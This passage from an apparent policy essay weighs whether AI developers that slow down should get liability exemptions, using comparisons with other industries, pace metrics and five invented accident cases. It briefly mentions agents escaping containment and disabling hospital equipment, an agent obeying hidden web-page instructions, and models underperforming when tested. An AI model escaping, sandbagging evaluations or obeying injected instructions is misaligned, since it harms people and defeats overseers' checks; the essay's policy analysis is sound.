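| Shield | What producing more meant for the company |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Up to $158 million in shared payments for each extra reactor, if any reactor had a large accident |
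| Vaccines | A tax on each extra dose |
| Small aircraft | 18 years of possible lawsuits for each extra plane |
| High-risk medical devices | A federal review for each new design, but not for extra copies |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defence | Nothing specific |

Of these arrangements, only the review of medical devices directly delays a product. A manufacturer must wait for FDA approval before it can sell a high-risk device, and its protection from lawsuits comes with that approval. Waiting longer than the FDA requires brings no extra protection. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, a developer would slow down only as much as the reviewers required, and the protection would be justified only to the extent that their judgement was sound.

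Under the nuclear pool, every reactor owner may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others operate. Five AI developers could match the $15 billion that reactor owners would share by promising $3 billion each. Each would then lose money if a reckless rival caused a disaster. They would still have a reason to race, and $15 billion is small compared with the damage Amodei feared, but these companies are wealthy enough to promise far more than reactor owners can.

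In the statement about its draft federal bill that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino cited nuclear safety law and the rules for high-risk medical devices as examples of federal law overriding state law. In both cases, a federal agency must approve the reactor or device before anyone uses it, while under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge to stop a model. The nuclear comparison also supports Cimino's promise to preserve state tort law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company over plutonium contamination.

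AI differs from these industries most in why it might receive protection. Congress shielded them to get reactors built, keep vaccines available and bring Cessna back into production. A shield suits that purpose because it makes each extra sale less risky for the seller. AI developers have not threatened to leave the market, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public without a shield. An ordinary shield would encourage AI developers to release more. To slow a developer down, lawmakers would have to make the protection depend on its pace, and none of these laws offers a tested way to measure that.

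## Should a firm that slows down be exempt?

No bill appears to protect developers from liability simply for slowing down, so the arguments concern a hypothetical law. Suppose Congress barred injury claims against any developer that was keeping to an official limit on its pace when the harm occurred. Someone hurt by that developer's model could not sue it for negligence or over a defective product, while someone who suffered the same injury from a faster developer's model still could.

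### Accountability at any pace

The argument against such a law has four premises:

1. A victim loses as much whether the developer worked quickly or slowly.
2. A developer can slow down and still be careless.
3. The prospect of paying damages makes developers more careful, and sometimes slower.
4. An exemption would remove that pressure.

A victim's loss is the same whether or not the developer slowed down. A patient whose ventilator stops during a cyberattack suffers no less because the developer waited six months before releasing the model. Supporters of the exemption could answer that the wait prevented other accidents, but if it cut the expected number of injuries from ten to five, the five people still hurt would lose the right to sue. This shows only that somebody should compensate them. A public fund like the one for vaccine injuries could do that, so the reason for making the developer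 pay has to be how liability affects its behaviour.

A developer that slows down can still be careless, so a court concerned with caution can ask what the developer did with the extra time rather than exempt it for the delay. The stronger argument for an exemption is that companies that choose to slow down are usually the careful ones, which makes pace a rough sign of care. Anthropic may be an example. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). But if the law rewarded slowness, a careless company could also wait six weeks without making those improvements.

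The evidence on whether liability makes developers slow down is mixed. Sacks, in the post that Townhall reprinted, called it "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some raw power for reliability. In *The Real AI Fear* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Andy Kessler gives an example from the car industry. BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany in 2024 for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and this year both went back to systems that require an attentive driver. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that they feared having to pay for crashes that the driver would otherwise have paid for. If he is right, liability made two companies withdraw a product, though that doesn't show that it slowed their research.

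The evidence from AI companies gives Sacks less support. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic had no exemption that year. Nobody can test whether it would have gone faster without the threat of lawsuits, but the threat clearly did not prevent a large acceleration.

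An exemption would weaken the pressure to be careful. The invented developer, for example, stopped spending on safety once it no longer had to pay for accidents. Outsiders such as Hugging Face would lose most, because a developer has little other reason to count the harm to them. Josh Marshall makes this point about technology companies generally in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. He is no admirer of Sacks but agrees with him that liability is a key issue, because he thinks these companies have grown for 25 years without properly accounting for the costs they impose on others.

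An early exemption may also be hard to withdraw. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, cite Section 230 as a warning. They accept the common view that the 1996 law made the modern internet possible, but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. Courts have only recently begun to find ways around it. The comparison is imperfect because platforms did not have to do anything like slowing down to earn their immunity, but it is still a reason to put an expiry date on any protection for AI developers.

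### Why lawsuits are not enough

Someone can accept all of this and still think that liability is a poor way to control AI. That argument has three premises:

1. Courts usually award damages only after the harm.
2. Victims of AI often cannot prove what caused their harm.
3. No payment can make up for the worst catastrophes.

The usual reply to the first is that companies take care in advance because they expect to pay later, but a company without enough money to cover the damage expects to pay only part of it. Courts can also order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, as Florida has asked one to do, but only if a judge learns of the danger in time.

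It can be hard to prove that a developer is responsible for a harm. A developer can blame a user who bypassed its safeguards, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would limit that defence to sophisticated attacks, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and then blame whoever broke them. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that courts consider how robust the safeguards were and whether a human supervised the agent, which they can do without knowing why the model acted as it did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, notes that courts sometimes cannot establish causation even in controlled medical settings, and argues that they will do worse with autonomous AI unless developers document their work. An exemption for firms that slow down would not help with this problem, but a legal duty to keep records would.

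The premise about catastrophes is the strongest. An October 2026 essay on Common Dreams, written before Anthropic sold its shares, starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that somebody insures, regulates or compensates the harm a company does. Insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nothing can compensate for the end of civilisation, and Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The essay concludes that only regulation in advance, including a power to halt training, can work.

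Anthropic's computing contracts add a reason to doubt that a developer will slow down by itself. The company had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $41 billion a year, or $20 billion for a six-month pause. A 10% chance of owing $3 billion after a cyberattack like the invented one has an expected cost of $300 million. Anthropic could use the idle machines to serve customers, so it would not waste the whole $20 billion, but the contracts are still a much stronger incentive to keep going than the lawsuits are to slow down.

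None of this supports an exemption. The essay itself argues for enforceable liability as well as licensing, and for making executives who override safety findings pay out of their own pockets. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, supports holding them liable in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), but objects to people on the libertarian right who treat liability as an argument against regulation. It would also be a mistake to treat the limits of lawsuits as a reason to abolish them, because courts can still compensate the patient on the ventilator even if they can't compensate anyone for a disaster that kills millions.

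RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) describes a different worry, that a single catastrophic accident could bankrupt a fully liable company and perhaps its whole industry. The commentary offers this as a motive for companies to seek protection, which is plausible. But the risk of bankruptcy is a better argument for a liability cap or compulsory insurance than for exempting slower developers, because they could go bankrupt too.

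### Repaying lost market share

The economic argument for the exemption has three premises:

1. A developer that slows down loses business to faster rivals.
2. The public benefits from its slowness and should share the cost.
3. Relief from liability is a good way to share it.

Critics of pacing dispute that slowing down loses developers business. According to The American Conservative, AI companies lose money because racing is so expensive, and slowing down together would let them cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that a company's voluntary limits become an advantage when the state imposes them on rivals less able to bear them. Both objections apply to a slowdown that binds everyone, but a developer that slows down alone gets neither benefit and can lose customers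 the same day.

But slowing down alone also does the public less good, because those customers may move to a more dangerous model. The first two premises therefore conflict to some extent, since the developer loses most when it slows down alone.

The weakest part of the argument is its use of liability relief to compensate developers for slowing down. Suppose two developers each lose $2 billion in sales by waiting six months. One has good safeguards and expects to pay $50 million in damages over that period, while the other has poor safeguards and expects to pay $1 billion. The exemption is worth $50 million to the careful developer and $1 billion to the careless one, although both lost the same sales. If Congress wants to repay lost sales, a tax credit or a government contract would be fairer, and taxpayers would bear the cost instead of the people the models injure. A rule that slowed every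 developer equally would reduce the need to repay anyone.

### Treating cautious and reckless developers alike

Supporters can also appeal to fairness:

1. A cautious developer deserves less blame than a reckless one.
2. The law should treat them differently.
3. Present law treats them the same.

The first two claims are easy to accept, but the third is mostly false, because negligence law and punitive damages already depend on how the developer behaved. Strict product liability does not, but a cautious developer should have fewer defects to pay for.

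*Catastrophic Liability* identifies a real unfairness. When a developer publicly acknowledges a catastrophic risk and commits to a safety standard, it strengthens the argument that reasonable care requires that standard. A company that promised three months of testing and did two may look worse to a jury than a rival that promised nothing and did one. Courts reduce this problem by treating a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal test, because companies would otherwise write undemanding rules. A legislature could go further and tell juries this explicitly. That would protect a company with high standards no matter how fast it worked, while an exemption for slowing down would also protect a company with no standards.

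### Recording and sharing dangers

Ramakrishnan's fear that lawsuits discourage safety research gives supporters their best argument:

1. Developers fear that plaintiffs will use their records of dangers against them.
2. That fear makes them record and share less.
3. When they share less, more accidents happen.
4. An exemption would remove the fear.

The fear is reasonable, as the Tumbler Ridge families' use of OpenAI's internal discussions illustrates. There is less evidence that it changes what companies share, because they have other reasons for secrecy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share, and has not said whether it reported the breach of Australian government websites to the EU's AI Office. It attributes this at least partly to doubt about what the law requires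 companies to report. When Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An exemption from injury claims would not have addressed the doubt about reporting rules or Anthropic's concerns about disclosure.

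Sharing seems to prevent accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* points to cybersecurity, where researchers who find a weakness tell the developer privately so that it can fix the problem before criminals hear of it. The paper also argues that openness reduces the liability of responsible developers, whereas supporters of an exemption fear that it increases liability. Either can happen, depending on whether the company acted on what it found.

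Even if fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle to sharing information, a fast developer with the most dangerous models would still have reason to keep quiet if only firms that slow down were exempt. Giving the information legal protection, whoever shares it, is a more direct solution.

### Who would measure pace?

An official would also have to decide which developers were slow. Counting releases is easy, but it would have misled officials in 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump at Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included. If the exemption depended on limiting releases, a company could keep it by releasing nothing new while its internal models improved every month.

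Limits on the computing power used in training would have failed too. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

Officials could try to measure capability directly, but the estimates can be imprecise. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Congress protected developers whose models were improving at less than twice the old rate, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic qualified. Individual tests can be even less precise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of the longest tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ranged from 5 to 66 hours of human work, because the model had solved some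 of the hardest problems in the test. Developers might also train a model to perform badly when officials tested it, although the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, thinks auditors could probably detect this.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version learned that Anthropic thought it was below two, but little about how close it was. If immunity from injury claims depended on such a threshold, every developer would have a reason to estimate that it was just below it.

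OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing important mathematical results. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain scores until they can understand and monitor their models better. He admits that companies test on different texts, that the score does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief does not think the companies' scores are directly comparable.

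Perplexity doesn't capture reasoning, and this flaw would matter most if it were used to decide exemptions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI made nearly all its progress in later stages of training. By this measure, OpenAI would have appeared to almost pause for years while its models learned to reason through hard problems.

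Measures of how a company uses its computers face similar problems. AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A developer could get around the first requirement by selling computing time to a friendly company that used it to generate training data, then buying the data back. AI Futures Project would ban such purchases and give auditors the same access as employees. It would require publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and a company gains less from passing off such work as safety research if its rivals can read the results.

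Another of its options is to bar developers from using models less than nine months old for AI research. An auditor would then have to decide what counts as using a model. That would be difficult at Anthropic, for example, which says Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development but plays some part in more than 90% of it (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). Anthropic also calculated that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, but it measured only one week in July.

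It isn't obvious who should do the measuring. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR was independent. The American Conservative says that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't control METR's findings. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

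Even if the evaluator is trusted, an injured patient who wanted to dispute a developer's exemption would need evidence that the developer might keep confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A judge could let the patient's lawyers read such evidence in confidence, but they would have to pay experts to argue about the speed of research before anyone discussed the injury. In an ordinary negligence case, they need only investigate the precaution the developer failed to take.

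AI Futures Project considers pace an imperfect proxy for risk and would ideally limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap it, at about 1% a month in the group's example. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could misuse the system against a company it disliked. If lawmakers accepted those dangers and based an exemption on such estimates, they would reward developers for being safe, and a fast developer could qualify.

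### Narrower protections

Some protections would still let victims recover their losses. One is a rebuttable presumption of due care, under which a court assumes the developer was careful until the plaintiff produces evidence that it was not. Dean Ball discusses this option as a variation on the plan in his paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan resembles California's SB 813 but would protect certified developers only from claims over misuse by their users. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own internal use of a model, so the protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

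A presumption of care would change little in most negligence cases, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It would matter more in a California design case, where part of the burden of proof falls on the developer. Legislators could strengthen the presumption by requiring unusually clear evidence to rebut it. Texas has a comparable rule for products that comply with mandatory federal safety standards. The plaintiff can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

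The Texas rule makes sense because a product that meets a safety standard is more likely to be safe. A slow schedule is much weaker evidence of care. A presumption would be easier to defend if developers earned it by passing an inspection of their safeguards, which they could do however fast they were working.

Relief from punitive damages would cost most victims nothing, because few would have received them. It would also make developers less afraid to write down what they find. But a developer that ignored its own written warnings most deserves punishment. New Jersey's rule for medicines deals with this by barring punitive damages over FDA-approved drugs unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented relevant information. An AI version would need a similar exception for a developer that knew of a serious danger and did nothing about it. Such a rule would also block much of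 Weil's plan to use punitive damages against the risk of uninsurable disasters.

The most promising of the three is protection for shared safety information. Congress gave hospitals similar protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can report errors to specialist organisations, and patients who sue generally cannot obtain the reports. They can still obtain their own medical records and use them to prove the error.

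The same division would suit AI. If OpenAI told other developers how its agents had escaped, a plaintiff could not use the report in court, but could still demand the original logs and the emails in which managers decided what to do. Without that limit, a company could hide embarrassing evidence by sending it to its rivals. Because the protection would not depend on pace, nobody would have to measure it, and fast developers, which may know of the worst dangers, could take part. An agreement to slow down would still face the antitrust problem that Felstead (2026) describes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

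### Five cases

Five invented accidents make the differences clearer.

1. A developer cuts its releases from three a year to two. Its testers find that agents can reach the internet through a server that supplies software, and a manager postpones the $200,000 repair. An agent gets out and disables equipment at a hospital, injuring a patient.
2. A developer pauses all training but keeps selling a chatbot that it knows gives wrong drug doses in long conversations. A user takes one and damages her kidneys.
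3. A federal agency orders a developer to hold back a safer model for four months. Meanwhile the older model, which controls a factory furnace, lets it overheat and burns a worker.
4. A developer releases a model every two months, with outside testing, constant monitoring and quick repairs. A hacker finds a method that no expert had foreseen and uses the model to wreck a water company's pumps.
5. A developer halts every training run, including a small one that would have stopped its agent from obeying instructions hidden in web pages. A month later the agent obeys one and switches off a warehouse's refrigeration, spoiling $3 million of farmers' produce.

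The table shows the most likely result for the injured person. It assumes that the exemption, the presumption and the relief from punitive damages all depend on meeting the pace limit, and that the protection for shared reports leaves original records available. The developer in the fourth case exceeds that limit, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption, the presumption or the relief from punitive damages.

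| Developer | Present law | Full exemption | Presumption of care | No punitive damages | Protected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed, left a known gap | Wins, perhaps with punitive damages | Loses | Wins | Wins compensation only | Same as present law |
| Paused training, sold a faulty model | Wins, perhaps with punitive damages | Loses | Wins | Wins compensation only | Same as present law |
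| Slowed on government orders | Wins only if the developer could have repaired the older model | Loses | Same as present law | Same as present law | Same as present law |
| Raced with every reasonable precaution | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably loses | Probably loses |
| Delayed a safety fix | Probably wins | Loses | Probably wins | Probably wins | Probably wins |

The hospital patient has the simplest claim. A $200,000 repair costs little compared with the danger of an escaped agent, and the testers' finding would rebut any presumption that the developer had been careful. If the developer had shared the finding with its competitors, the patient could still use the original test results and the manager's message as evidence. A full exemption would leave her with nothing because the developer had released two models that year instead of three, even though the number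 of releases had nothing to do with the flaw in its defences.

The chatbot user should win as well. The pause covered models that nobody was using, while the company kept supplying one it knew was faulty. Lawmakers could let her sue by limiting the exemption to models trained during the slowdown. Under the broader exemption, the developer would earn money from the old model and pay nothing for its errors, so the developer would have little reason to fix them.

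The developer that obeyed the government has the best claim to protection, and present law already gives it most of what it deserves. The burned worker cannot reasonably blame it for withholding a model that a federal agency had forbidden it to supply. Makers of generic drugs avoid some claims for a similar reason. But if the order left the developer free to add a temperature limit to the older model, the worker can sue it for not doing so. If only the successor would have prevented the burn, the worker may recover nothing from anyone, because the federal government is generally immune from claims over its officials' policy choices. That is a reason for the government to compensate people whom its orders leave with no one to sue.

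The water company would probably lose against the fast developer, which had taken every precaution that a reasonable company would. A California jury judging the design with hindsight might find in the water company's favour. The water company would win if courts adopted Weil's strict liability for frontier models. If courts also exempted slow developers, the careful, fast developer would have to pay for the pumps, while the slow one with the hole in its defences would owe the hospital patient nothing.

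The farmers' claim is the hardest to decide. Suppose the training run would have cost $1 million and prevented $30 million of expected harm. Skipping it looks negligent, especially if the developer could instead have filtered the hidden instructions or withdrawn the agent. The developer's best reply is that a halt with exceptions is hard to enforce, because any company could call a training run a repair. A jury might accept that if the halt was reducing a much larger danger, but would probably ask why the developer had kept selling the agent.

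An exemption would make this kind of accident more likely. The developer would owe the farmers nothing if it left the fault alone, but could lose its protection against every other claim if it broke the halt to fix it. Lawmakers would have to make an exception for repairs, and officials would then have to decide which training runs were repairs and which made the model more capable, even though a single run can do both.
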